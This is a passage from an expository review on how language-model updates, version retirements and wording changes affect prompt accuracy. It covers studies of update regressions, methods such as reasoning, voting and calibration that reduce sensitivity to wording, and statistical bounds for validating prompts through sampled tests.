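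The paper reports that translated prompts gave better accuracy than the originals reused unchanged, both for single models and for systems in which several models work together. However, a translated prompt might do better because the rewriting added useful advice. To tell whether the differences between the two models matter, the translated prompt also has to be more accurate than a general rewrite that ignores the old model. The method needs a search on both models for every practice task, so it makes most sense for a developer with many prompts to move. With only one or two, it may be simpler to revise and test them directly on the new model.

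## Keeping a prompt when the model is updated

A developer can end up using a different model without choosing to. Some companies offer a model under a general name, such as gpt-3.5-turbo, and can replace the model behind that name without telling customers. Ma, Yang and Kästner note in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* (2024) that OpenAI had done this twice by November 2023. Companies also offer dated versions, such as gpt-3.5-turbo-0613, which are meant to stay the same until they are retired. After that, requests to the old version fail and the developer has to switch to another.

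An update regression is a case that an older version of a model got right and a newer one gets wrong under the same prompt. After a small update, the old and new versions often agree more than unrelated models do, but an update can also reverse which of two prompts is better.

### Early evidence from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. Accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. The prompt included an instruction to think step by step, and the March version did, writing 638 characters on average. The June version wrote about four, almost always just "No". Half of the numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "No" would score 50%. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 49.6% to 76.2% over the same three months.

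In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) objected that this was a change in behaviour, not a loss of capability. In the programming test, the newer GPT-4 added text that wasn't code, and Chen and colleagues counted only replies that ran unedited. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that slightly different prompts would bring out the old capability again. They may well be right, but the update still broke software that ran those replies directly.

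Ma and colleagues tested four prompts for detecting toxic comments on five versions of GPT-3.5 released between March 2022 and September 2023. They treated every pair of versions as a possible update and used two datasets, which made 80 comparisons. Accuracy fell in 47 of them (58.8%). This figure is only a rough guide to how often an update lowers accuracy, because the comparisons overlap and one poor version worsens the result of every update to it.

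The most accurate prompt also changed between versions. On 1,000 online comments, a detailed description of toxicity was the best of the four prompts for the first four versions, but on the fifth, a short instruction with two solved examples was 8.7 points more accurate. Only 41 of these comments were toxic, so labelling every comment harmless would have scored 95.9%, more than any prompt did on any version. The accuracy figures therefore mostly reflect how often a version flagged harmless comments, although Ma and colleagues report similar results for F1.

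Confidence gave limited protection against update regressions. In 63.8% of them, the model gave the same answer in all 20 repeated runs. An update, unlike a prompt edit, changes the calculation that produces the margin, so a list of uncertain questions is a less reliable guide to what an update will break.

### Two fixed prompts for judging search results

Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) ran the most detailed test of fixed prompts across model versions in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*. They had successive versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama grade how relevant a passage is to a search query, from 0 to 3, and compared the grades with those of human assessors. They ran the models at temperature zero on test collections from 2019 and 2020.

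Yu and colleagues kept two prompts fixed. With UMBRELA, the model reads a description of the grades, follows a short procedure and gives a grade directly. EXAM uses a list of questions that a good passage should answer. The model rates how well the passage answers each one, and these ratings determine the grade. The earliest version in each model family wrote the questions for each query once, and all later versions used the same questions, so any change in the grades came from the grading and not from the questions.

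The table shows the results of three GPT versions on the 2019 data. "Exact" is the share of passages to which the model and the human assessors gave the same grade, and "correlation" measures how closely the two sets of grades rise and fall together.

| Model | UMBRELA, exact | EXAM, exact | UMBRELA, correlation | EXAM, correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 55.80% | 38.95% | 0.609 | 0.420 |
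| GPT-5 mini | 35.63% | 45.06% | 0.557 | 0.366 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 35.13% | 44.52% | 0.578 | 0.449 |

On GPT-4o mini, UMBRELA led EXAM by 16.85 points. On GPT-5 mini, UMBRELA's score fell by 20.17 points and EXAM's rose by 6.11, leaving UMBRELA 9.43 points behind. A developer who had tested both prompts on the old version and kept the better one would have been using the worse one after the update. The order also reversed on the 2020 data, where UMBRELA fell from 60.26% to 38.71% and EXAM rose from 50.40% to 51.44%. Switching to EXAM would have recovered only part of the loss, since neither prompt on GPT-5 mini matched UMBRELA on GPT-4o mini.

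The correlations show a smaller effect. They don't change if a model lowers every grade by the same amount, and UMBRELA's stayed ahead on all three versions. GPT-5 mini probably shifted the boundaries between grades more than it lost the ability to tell good passages from bad ones. Someone could therefore have kept UMBRELA for ranking passages, but not for assigning exact grades.

Other model families also differ in how updates affect their scores. Gemini Flash Lite improved with each version under both prompts. Under EXAM on the 2019 data, Qwen fell from 47.87% with version 2.5 to 15.15% with version 3, then rose to 56.43% with version 3.5. A prompt that seems to stop working after one update may therefore work again after the next.

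### How many correct judgments an update loses

Yu and colleagues also counted update regressions, combining the two years. Under UMBRELA, the rates they discuss range from 2.3%, for the update from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8, to 28.0%, for GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini. The 28.0% cannot be a share of the older model's correct judgments, as their text describes it, because accuracy fell by about 21 points from about 58%. GPT-5 mini must therefore have got wrong at least 36% of the judgments that GPT-4o mini got right.

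The figures are consistent with each other if they are shares of all the passages judged. For instance, on 6.7% of passages Llama 3.1 was wrong and Llama 3 was right, and on 21.8% Llama 3 was wrong and Llama 3.1 was right. The difference of 15.1 points matches the rise in accuracy between the two. The last column of the next table divides each rate by the older version's accuracy to estimate what share of that version's correct judgments became wrong after the update.

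| Update | Prompt | Regressions, share of all judgments | Regressions, share of earlier correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 | UMBRELA | 2.3% | about 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 | UMBRELA | 4.8% | about 11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 | EXAM | 11.5% | about 23% |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | UMBRELA | 6.7% | about 29% |
| GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini | EXAM | 11.5% | about 25% |
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | UMBRELA | 22.6% | about 38% |
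| GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini | UMBRELA | 28.0% | about 48% |

The choice of denominator matters most for Llama. Its accuracy rose from about 23% to 39%, but 6.7% of all its answers went from right to wrong, which is more than a quarter of the answers the old version got right.

Minor updates caused fewer regressions. Google released Gemini Flash 3.5 to 3.8 within three and a half months in 2026, and under UMBRELA the regression rate fell over these releases, reaching 2.3% at the last update. Some of that 2.3% may be run-to-run variation. Yu and colleagues ran the Gemini versions three times and found that accuracy hardly changed, but individual grades could still have changed between runs.

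The researchers gave Gemini 3.8 Flash both versions' reasoning for each regression in the Gemini Flash family and asked it to identify the newer version's mistake. Under UMBRELA, the most common diagnosis, at 31.3%, was that the newer version gave too much weight to one detail. Under EXAM, 33.3% of the diagnoses were that the newer version's threshold for relevance was too strict, and 18.3% were that its final grade contradicted its reasoning. These diagnoses don't show that newer versions make such mistakes more often, because nobody classified the older versions' errors in the same way.

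### Updates measured with repeated runs

Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, separated real changes from chance by asking GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each of 900 questions 50 times. They counted a question as reliably better or worse only if its success rate moved by at least 20 points and the difference was statistically significant after correcting for testing many questions. When they shuffled the version labels 1,000 times, this rule produced almost no false changes.

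| Update | Test | Change in accuracy, points | Reliably better | Reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Academic knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Competition mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Following exact instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Academic knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Competition mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
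| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Following exact instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

Every update made the model reliably worse on some questions, even when it raised the average score. The shares of questions affected would probably be lower on an ordinary set, because Xu and Wu chose tests with many questions that these models answer correctly only some of the time.

A single run per version would have been a poor way to identify regressions. When Xu and Wu drew one answer per question from each version, they found 175 changes from right to wrong, of which only 87 were reliable regressions. Another 115 reliable regressions did not appear as changes from right to wrong.

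The old objection about output format also applies to part of these results. The test of exact instructions has a strict scorer and a loose one, which ignores surface differences in layout. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points lower than GPT-5.5 with the strict scorer, but only 0.04 points lower with the loose one. Almost all of the decline was therefore in formatting details, and a developer whose program accepts such differences would hardly have noticed it.

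Knowing what an update broke in one model family is little help in predicting what an update will break in another. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) compared small Llama and Qwen models on 2,000 exam questions, with ten runs each. Llama 3.1 scored 1.6 points higher than Llama 3 overall but got worse at physics. Qwen 3 scored 2.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5 but got worse at law. Among questions with room to change in both families, the changes correlated at only 0.11.

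### Requirements that the prompt leaves out

Some of the behavior a developer relies on may never have been requested in the prompt. A travel assistant might warn about the weather only because the current version of the model tends to, so the developer has no reason to ask for it.

In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) collected 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Each prompt stated ten of the 20, rotated so that every requirement appeared in half of the prompts. They measured how often the answers met each requirement. In 41.1% of cases, models met a requirement at least 98% of the time without being told to. A developer who tests only the answers could easily believe that the prompt ensures this behaviour.

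Models were less likely to keep doing something after an update if the prompt didn't ask for it. Yang and colleagues compared three versions each of GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B. When a requirement was missing from the prompt, the rate at which answers met it fell by more than 20% in 5.9% of cases, almost twice as often as when the prompt stated it. For example, GPT-4o became 48% less likely to write answers that were easy to skim between its May and August 2024 versions. The researchers suggest that updates tend to make models better at following instructions while changing what they do by default.

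Stating every requirement in the prompt can make a model less reliable at meeting each one. Yang and colleagues measured a drop of up to 19% as they added requirements to a single prompt. It makes more sense to state only the most important requirements and to test the unstated ones at every update.

### How training changes sensitivity

Each new version of a model comes from further training. Zhang and colleagues studied how training changes a model's reaction to irrelevant text, using Olmo 3 7B, whose developers published copies saved at many points in its training. They measured instability, the average size of the change in a question's success rate. Instability grew during the first and longest stage, in which the model learns to continue ordinary text. It rose sharply early in the next stage and then settled at a lower level.

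The later stages, known as post-training, turn such a model into an assistant. Training on example answers changed Olmo's accuracy modestly but raised its instability substantially. Training on pairs of better and worse answers then raised both. Instability also rose between the base and post-trained versions of two other models, from 3.7 to 6.3 points for Qwen3.5 9B and from 6.7 to 8.4 for Gemma 4 12B. Gemma's average loss on its worst tenth of questions rose from 24.5 to 40.7 points.

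Qwen's accuracy rose by only 1.3 points, so greater ability does not explain the change there. The prompt's layout might explain some of it, because Zhang and colleagues used each assistant's own conversation format but a generic format for base models that had none.

Post-training also changed which questions were fragile. For Gemma, the changes on individual questions before post-training had a correlation of 0.01 with those after it. An update that repeats only the post-training, on the same base model, could therefore outdate a developer's list of fragile questions.

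### Pinning a version until it retires

A developer can avoid silent updates by pinning, which means requesting a dated version by its full name. The model then stays the same, though the same prompt may still give different answers from run to run. On a commercial service, this works only until the company retires the version. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) lists the notice that companies promise. OpenAI gives at least six months for its generally available models but as little as two weeks for previews, and Anthropic gives at least 60 days. OpenAI scheduled several widely used models, including GPT-4 and o1, to shut down on a single day, 23 October 2026. Developers who run an open model on their own machines can keep the files and continue using the same version.

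Kim searched the code-sharing site GitHub for changes that moved an application off a retired model, and estimates that 82% of them came after the model's shutdown date. Two people checked a sample and classified 40% of its late changes as repairs and 45% as planned changes with no sign of a failure, so the 82% is not an estimate of how many applications broke. The search misses developers who never mentioned the old model's name and those who never switched models.

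Longer notice seems to help developers move on time. About 89% of the moves away from Anthropic's models, which had 60 to 114 days' notice, came late, compared with 13% for an OpenAI service that had a year's notice. Leaving that service required developers to rewrite code instead of changing a name, which may also have made them plan ahead.

Most developers changed little besides the model's name. In applications that only send prompts, the median change added six lines. About 8% of all changes modified a prompt, and 4.5% of the descriptions mentioned an evaluation or a regression suite. Some developers may have tested without recording it, but many probably learned from their users how the new version behaved. Failures were not always obvious. In one application that identified dog breeds, the error-handling code always answered "Golden Retriever", which hid the model's shutdown.

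### Regression suites and the cost of rewriting

A regression suite is a fixed set of tests that a developer runs before every change. In ordinary software, one failed test signals a fault. Ma and colleagues argue that this rule can't work for language models, because 10.9% of predictions went from right to wrong in their updates. They propose testing groups of similar cases and raising an alarm when a group's accuracy falls by more than a set amount. In their data on software discussions, 90% of the regressions were on toxic discussions, which made up only 42.5% of the set. Overall accuracy would not have shown this concentration.

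The developer should save the old version's answers, running each prompt several times, while the service still offers it. After the shutdown, the developer can't find out whether the old version had always failed a certain case or how much its answers varied. Software can reduce the work of comparing the old answers with the new ones. *RETAIN* (Dixit, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested a tool that groups and describes the differences between two models' answers. The 12 participants found 165 errors with the tool and 86 with a spreadsheet in the same amount of time.

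When the tests fail, the developer may have to rewrite the prompt. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) describes two times that Tursio, a company whose product turns questions into database queries, had to switch models. Its old prompts passed all of its tests on GPT-4-32k, 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview and 98% on GPT-4.1. Many of the failures on GPT-4.1 involved instructions the prompts had left out, such as to sort by date when a user asks about a trend "over time". This fits Yang and colleagues' finding about unstated requirements.

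The new prompts spelled out such rules and passed every test on GPT-4.1. That result doesn't show how the prompts would do on new questions, because Tursio had used the failed tests to guide the rewriting. The company therefore built another set of 110 questions from its customers' use, which still needed checking by hand. It also had little time, because OpenAI had given only three months' notice before retiring GPT-4.5-preview.

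Rewriting a prompt for a new model isn't always worth the effort. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes a company that had to replace Claude 3 Haiku in a question-answering system that handles 5.3 million conversations a month. The company faces such a replacement about every 12 months. The candidates came from other developers, and most answered more questions correctly with the old prompt than Claude 3 Haiku had, even though an old prompt might be expected to do worse after such a switch than after an ordinary update. One of them, Qwen3 32B, first needed examples of the required output format.

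Casey and colleagues then tried five rewritten prompts on Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, and none was clearly better on both of their test sets. One automatic rewrite gained about 8 points on the company's own questions but nothing on the public set, and with it the model declined to answer more often. Another lost about 3 points on the public set. Their tests were small, so they could have missed a gain of a few points. It is still sensible to run the old prompt on the new version before rewriting it, and to keep a rewrite only if it does better on questions that weren't used to write it.

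## Reducing the effect of wording when it cannot be predicted

Developers who can't predict which prompt changes will alter an answer can still try to make answers depend less on wording. They can combine answers from several prompt formats, correct the answer probabilities, train the model on varied formats, or have the model reason before it answers. Each method can make answers steadier on average, but none makes them independent of wording.

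### Reasoning before answering

In their study of irrelevant text, Zhang and colleagues normally asked models for an answer with a brief explanation. With this instruction, a model can choose an option before working out the answer, as GPT-5.4 did with 22 / 2 + 9. The researchers also tested GPT-4.1 with an instruction to think step by step. The table shows the effect of the made-up words under each instruction, in percentage points.

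| Test | Instability, brief explanation | Instability, step by step | Worst-tail degradation, brief explanation | Worst-tail degradation, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 4.3 | 1.3 | 19.7 | 6.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | 5.6 | 2.3 | 22.7 | 3.7 |
| SimpleQA Verified | 3.1 | 1.7 | 11.8 | 7.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 1.0 | 0.8 | 5.4 | 4.8 |

The improvement was smaller on SimpleQA, probably because reasoning can correct a calculation but can't supply a missing fact. On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-4.1 gave few right answers to begin with, so few could be lost. Replies also grew longer, from 304 to 503 tokens on MMLU-Pro and from 111 to 207 on SimpleQA.

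More reasoning helped only up to a point. At low effort, GPT-5.4 wrote about 130 tokens of reasoning per MMLU-Pro question, which was enough to make it nearly as stable as GPT-5.5. Going from medium to high effort did not reduce worst-tail degradation for either model. High effort eliminated most of GPT-5.4's calculation errors, but the model still sometimes solved a different problem from the one asked or applied the wrong rule.

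### Why reasoning helps less with typos

Romanou and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning helped much less than it did for GPT-4.1 on MMLU-Pro, where it removed 70% of the instability. They tested Claude Opus 4.5 on six benchmarks, with and without typos, dropped words and extra spaces in the prompts. These edits lowered accuracy from 92.00% to 89.21% without reasoning (2.79 points) and from 93.02% to 90.64% with it (2.38 points). Reasoning therefore removed about 15% of the loss, though the paper prints 17%.

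The two results don't contradict each other, because the GPT-4.1 figures measure instability, while the Claude figures measure net loss, in which gains and losses cancel. GPT-4.1's average accuracy on MMLU-Pro changed by 0.0 points both with and without step-by-step reasoning, so a test of net loss would have shown no benefit from the reasoning. Claude's individual answers may also have become steadier than its average suggests, but a single run per prompt can't show this.

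Whether reasoning reduces the net loss in accuracy also seems to depend on the kind of change. With GPT-5.4, made-up words lowered average accuracy on MMLU-Pro by 2.1 points without reasoning and by 0.3 at high effort. Zhu and colleagues tested the same model on four other benchmarks, replacing a character with one from a neighbouring key in a tenth of the words. Accuracy fell by 9.3 points without reasoning and by 14.7 at high effort, although the model did about equally well on clean prompts in both settings.

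A likely reason is that irrelevant text leaves the question intact, while a typo can damage the information that the reasoning starts from. This explains why reasoning might not help with typos, but not why it would make the loss larger. Romanou and colleagues had GPT-5 grade Claude's reasoning, and the edits lowered the grade by about two points out of 100. Higher grades correlated with correct answers, but the grader knew the right answer and may have marked down reasoning that reached a different one.

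Correcting typos before the model answers is also unreliable. In small tests with Llama 3.1 8B, Zhu and colleagues used yes-or-no questions about a passage. A spell-checker recovered 30% of the accuracy lost when the typos were wrong keys, but lowered accuracy further when they were swapped letters. Having the model rewrite the prompt first lowered accuracy on the questions with wrong-key typos from 73% to 13%, because the rewrite changed the passage. A spell-checker also can't recover a mistyped digit, since the result is still a valid number.

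An instruction to reason is itself a prompt change, and it can also change a model's answers. Across 83,870 questions, Romanou and colleagues found that Claude got 3,413 right only with step-by-step reasoning and 1,454 right only without it. A developer who adds the instruction to a working prompt should therefore test it like any other edit.

### A bound on the effect of more reasoning

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness*, try to explain mathematically why reasoning steadies answers but doesn't remove the effect of wording. They treat reasoning as a repeated step *f*, which takes the previous hidden state *h* and a numerical form of the prompt, *x*, and produces the next hidden state. They assume that *f* is Lipschitz continuous, which means that its output can change only in proportion to its inputs:

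‖*f*(*h*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>1</sub>) − *f*(*h*<sub>2</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub>)‖ ≤ γ‖*h*<sub>1</sub> − *h*<sub>2</sub>‖ + *C*‖*x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub>‖.

They also assume that γ is below 1, so that each step shrinks any difference carried over from the step before. If an edit shifts the prompt by δ, the resulting shift ε in the hidden state after *K* steps satisfies

‖ε<sub>*K*</sub>‖ ≤ (*A*γ<sup>*K*</sup> + *C*(1 − γ<sup>*K*</sup>)/(1 − γ))‖δ‖,

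where *A* is the largest possible first shift relative to the size of the edit. As *K* grows, the first term fades and the second approaches *C*/(1 − γ), because the model uses the edited prompt again at every step. Wang and colleagues conclude that longer reasoning dampens a disturbance but can't eliminate it.

The formula supports this less well than it seems to. More steps lower the bound only if *A* is greater than the limit, *C*/(1 − γ). If γ is 0.5 and *C* is 1, the limit is 2. When *A* is 6, the bound falls from 4 after one step to 3 after two and 2.25 after four, but when *A* is 1, it rises from 1.5 to 1.75 and then to 1.94. The paper's definitions appear to rule out an *A* above the limit. Reasoning starts from the same blank state under both prompts, so the first shift can be at most *C* times the edit, which is less than *C*/(1 − γ). A bound above zero also doesn't prove that some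 effect remains, since the real shift can be smaller than the bound.

The experiments are better evidence. Wang and colleagues gave four models many different prompts for each question, told them to reason in a set number of steps from 1 to 16, and measured how much the answers varied. The variation fell as the number of steps increased, then levelled off. The models did not always follow the instruction, so the researchers grouped answers by the number of steps actually written. Differences between easy and hard questions may therefore explain part of the pattern. The prompts came from automatic prompt optimizers, so some may have differed in content as well as wording.

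### Voting across formats

Another approach is to ask the same question in several formats and take the most common answer. This requires no training and no access to the model's probabilities, but using five formats takes about five times as much compute as using one.

Suppose a developer has 100 yes-or-no questions and five formats, each of which gets 70 right. If every format has an independent 70% chance of being right on each question, the chance that at least three are right is

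10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84.

The vote would get about 84 questions right. It would also be more consistent, since two separate votes would disagree on about 27% of questions, compared with 42% for two single formats.

Now suppose that three of the five formats use a separator that the model handles badly, and that all three fail on the same 30 questions. Their answers always match, so they outvote the other two, and the vote gets 70 questions right with five times as many model calls as a single format. Voting can also lower accuracy when errors are independent. If each format has a 40% chance of being right on a question, the vote has a 32% chance.

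In practice, a model's errors under different prompt formats are partly correlated. In the manual check by Hua and colleagues, a model was either right under all 12 templates or wrong under all of them on 73% of questions, and voting can't correct an answer that is wrong every time. It therefore makes sense to choose formats that differ in several features, so that one bad feature doesn't affect most of the votes. Errors might be less correlated in a vote among different models, because the questions on which wording changes the answer mostly differ between models, though the questions they find hard partly overlap.

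Seleznyov and colleagues tried voting with GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 on ten tasks. The average spread across formats fell from 3.2 to 1.8 points for GPT-4.1 and from 4.5 to 2.8 for DeepSeek V3, and it fell in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and task. Accuracy rose by only 0.1 points for each model, as one would expect if many errors are shared across formats.

A developer with access to the model's probabilities can average them across formats instead of counting votes. On eight smaller open models, averaging significantly reduced the spread for four but lowered accuracy, because one bad format can distort the average. For example, if three formats give the right answer to a yes-or-no question probabilities of 0.60, 0.60 and 0.05, the right answer wins the vote by two to one, but its average probability is only 0.42, so averaging selects the wrong answer.

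### Calibrating answer probabilities

Seleznyov and colleagues ran the averaging test as part of a larger comparison. They applied several methods to the same eight models, with up to 9 billion parameters, on 52 classification and multiple-choice tasks. The baseline was an ordinary prompt with two solved examples.

Batch calibration gave the best combination of low computation and lower spread. It assumes that a format can make a model favour one answer regardless of the question. The developer runs a batch of questions, calculates each answer's average log probability across the batch, and subtracts that average from the answer's log probability on each question. Suppose "yes" averages −0.4 and "no" averages −1.2, so the model favours "yes". On one question, "yes" has a log probability of −0.6 and "no" has −0.8. Subtracting the averages gives −0.2 for "yes" and 0.4 for "no", so the answer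 changes to "no".

Calibration raised average accuracy for all eight models and significantly reduced the spread for six. It needs no labelled examples and almost no extra computation. However, it requires the model's answer probabilities and a fixed set of answers, and it makes each answer depend on the other questions in the batch.

Calibration also works badly when one answer is much more common than the others. If 90% of messages are harmless, a model should usually answer "harmless", but calibration treats this as a bias and shifts some answers away from "harmless". Seleznyov and colleagues tested this by resampling every task so that the most common answer made up 90% of the examples. The table gives each method's average rank, where 1 is best, on a score that gives no credit for always choosing the most common answer.

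| Method | Extra cost | Rank, original data | Rank, 90% one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on varied formats | Training and labelled data | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Batch calibration | Almost none | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| Two solved examples only | None | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Averaging over formats | One run per format | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| Sensitivity-aware decoding | Several runs per question | 4.3 | 4.0 |

Sensitivity-aware decoding replaces random tokens in the prompt and penalises answers whose probability changes a lot. It ranked last in both conditions. Calibration did better than the plain prompt in the first condition but worse in the second, so a developer who uses calibration should check that the mix of answers in real use resembles the mix in the test.

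Choosing the most probable option, instead of letting the model write its answer, also made accuracy vary less between formats for all eight models. For Gemma 2 9B, the standard deviation across formats fell from about 16 points to 1.5. Hua and colleagues found the opposite, but they also varied the form of reply they required. In the 52-task comparison, a written answer had to match the expected text exactly, so much of the variation probably came from replies in the wrong form.

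### Training on varied formats

Training on varied formats ranked first in the table because it raised accuracy, but it did little for robustness. Seleznyov and colleagues trained each model on examples in many layouts using LoRA, which adjusts a small number of added parameters. Compared with the plain prompt, this significantly reduced the spread for one of the eight models and increased it for another, with no significant difference for the other six.

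Results changed little when the trained models were tested on new combinations of familiar format features. But when the training examples came from a different dataset, accuracy fell below that of the plain prompt, so the gain depended largely on training data that resembled the test tasks.

Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, found a clearer benefit, but from a lower starting point. In four base models, which had not yet learned to follow instructions, they compared training on many handwritten templates with training on one template per dataset. They trained on 48 datasets and tested on 11 others with different kinds of task. Scores from 0 to 1 measured how many words a reply shared with the reference answer. For Llama 3.2 1B, the score under the worst template rose from 0.210 to 0.363, but for Llama 3.1 8B, several multi-template methods lowered it.

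The two smaller models did best when each batch of training examples used only one template. Putting all the templates for an example into the same batch worked less well, because the templates required conflicting adjustments to 57% to 64% of the model's parameters. Combining the templates did narrow the gap between them, but mainly by lowering the best scores.

Sadrieh and Štefánik also tested two methods that penalise a model for treating equivalent prompts differently, one by comparing its output probabilities and the other by comparing its hidden states. Neither reliably beat training on varied templates. The hidden-state method distinguished equivalent prompts from different ones well when the text included the answer, as it did in training, but this advantage almost vanished when the model was given only the prompt.

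With every method, the gap between the best and worst templates was still 40% to 57% of performance, though scoring answers by counting shared words may exaggerate the gap. Training is done once, whereas solved examples make every request longer, so training suits developers with many requests. Solved examples may be enough for a model that is already strong. With four of them in the prompt, the untrained Qwen3 8B averaged 0.660, compared with 0.634 after single-template training and 0.673 with the best multi-template method.

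## Validating a prompt without a theory of what will break it

Validation means gathering evidence that a given model and prompt will perform acceptably in their intended use. Developers still need this evidence when they use reasoning, voting or calibration, which can make answers steadier but don't remove the effect of wording. Since no theory predicts which changes will be harmful, most of the evidence has to come from sampling.

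### What ordinary software testing assumes

Programmers can't test every possible input, so they divide inputs into groups that the program should treat alike and test a few from each. To test a ticketing program that charges children under 12 half price, a tester might try the ages 5, 11, 12 and 40. If 5 and 11 both get the discount, the tester has little reason to try 7, because the same line of code handles all three. The tester includes both 11 and 12 to check the boundary, where programmers most often make mistakes.

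Researchers have adapted this method to language models. Golsefid cites CheckList, a 2020 testing method that includes invariance tests, in which the tester makes an edit that should not affect the answer and counts any change in the answer as a failure. A failed test reveals a fault, but a pass is weaker evidence than it would be for the ticketing program, because the next typo may not have the same effect as the last one.

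Golsefid's own results show that a model's robustness to one kind of prompt change is a poor guide to its robustness to another. She expanded 100 school mathematics problems into 4,473 tests using seven kinds of change, most of them graded by severity. For each kind, she looked for the mildest level at which a model's accuracy fell below 80% of its accuracy on the original problems. That level depended on both the model and the kind of change. For example, GPT-4o mini broke down on some kinds of added context that Gemini 2.5 Flash handled well.

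Even changes of the same kind don't reliably have the same effect. Hu and colleagues found that whether a rewrite changes an answer can depend on the order of the options, and Zhang and colleagues found that the length of irrelevant text can change which questions it affects. The groups of prompts that behave alike may therefore be far smaller than any category a tester can name.

Random sampling doesn't need such groups, only test cases drawn at random from the same population as the cases the prompt will later be used on. It estimates how many prompts will fail, but not which ones.

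### What a clean test proves

Suppose a prompt fails on a share *q* of all rewordings. The chance that *n* independently drawn rewordings all pass is (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The upper bound with 95% confidence is the value of *q* at which this chance is 5%:

*q* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ 3/*n*.

| Rewordings tested without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
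| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Lowering the upper bound on a prompt's failure rate by a factor of ten takes about ten times as many tests. In a service with 100,000 requests a day, a prompt that passed all 100 of its tests could still fail almost 3,000 times a day. A prompt that fails once in 1,000 requests would pass all 100 tests about 90% of the time.

Each test can be a single run, because a user usually gets only one. The bound then covers all failures, whether they come from the wording or from run-to-run variation. Measuring how much the wording contributes requires repeated runs, but someone deciding whether to release a product may not need that measurement.

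*Black-Box Auditing of Epistemic Reliability in Multi-Agent Debate Distillation* (2026) derives an equivalent bound and proves that it remains valid even if the tester checks the result after every draw and stops at any point. The bound is useful only if every draw passes, because one failure reduces the guaranteed success rate to zero. A tester who expects a few failures should fix the number of draws beforehand and use the Clopper-Pearson bound, which is the failure rate at which a result at least as good as the observed one would have a 5% chance of occurring. With one failure in 100 draws, this bound is 4.7%, and with two it is 6.2%. To allow one failure with a bound of 3%, the tester needs 157 draws.

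The same method also gives a lower bound, but *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this bound is zero whenever the sample contains no failures. A test that finds no failures therefore can't distinguish a prompt that never fails from one that rarely fails.

The bound also becomes too optimistic if the developer tests many prompts and reports only the best. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) corrects for this by dividing the permitted 5% chance of a wrong bound among the candidates. With 20 candidates, each gets 0.25%, and 100 tests of the chosen prompt without a failure give a bound of 5.8% instead of 3.0%. Alternatively, the developer can choose the prompt on one set of cases and test only the winner on another. The bound from the second set needs no correction, as long as the developer doesn't change the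 prompt after seeing the result.

### Whose rewordings the sample contains

The bound holds for rewordings drawn in the same way as the tested ones, for one task and one version of the model. It also assumes the scoring is right. After an update, the developer needs new tests, because a new version can fail on cases the old one got right. Passing every test on billing questions also doesn't show that the prompt will work for questions on refunds.

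Testers most easily overlook the condition on how the rewordings are drawn. Many have a language model write them, which is easy, but the results may be easier to understand than what users type. Romanou and colleagues suggest this as one reason paraphrases had little effect in their tests. A model that paraphrases a question may standardize its language, and models may also do better on text written by other models. Either would make the tested prompt look more reliable than it is.

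In *Say It Another Way*, Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025) argue that when models paraphrase prompts freely, they miss linguistic and demographic features of real users' writing. They had models reword prompts using explicit linguistic rules based on how people write, and checked whether the results were realistic and kept the meaning. On MMLU and on BBQ, a test of social bias, these controlled rewordings revealed systematic weaknesses that free paraphrases had hidden.

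A small group of users can account for most failures. Suppose that 90% of users write much like the paraphrasing model and get a wrong answer 1% of the time, while the other 10% write differently and get a wrong answer 20% of the time. The overall failure rate is 2.9%, but a developer who tested with model-written paraphrases would measure about 1%. Testing more of these paraphrases would make the developer more confident in that estimate without bringing it closer to 2.9%.

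Real requests from the product's logs are the best source of test inputs, where privacy rules allow their use. A new product has no logs, so its developer could ask a range of people to write requests for the same tasks. Model-written rewordings are still useful for finding faults, but a bound based on them applies to users only if users write the way the model does.

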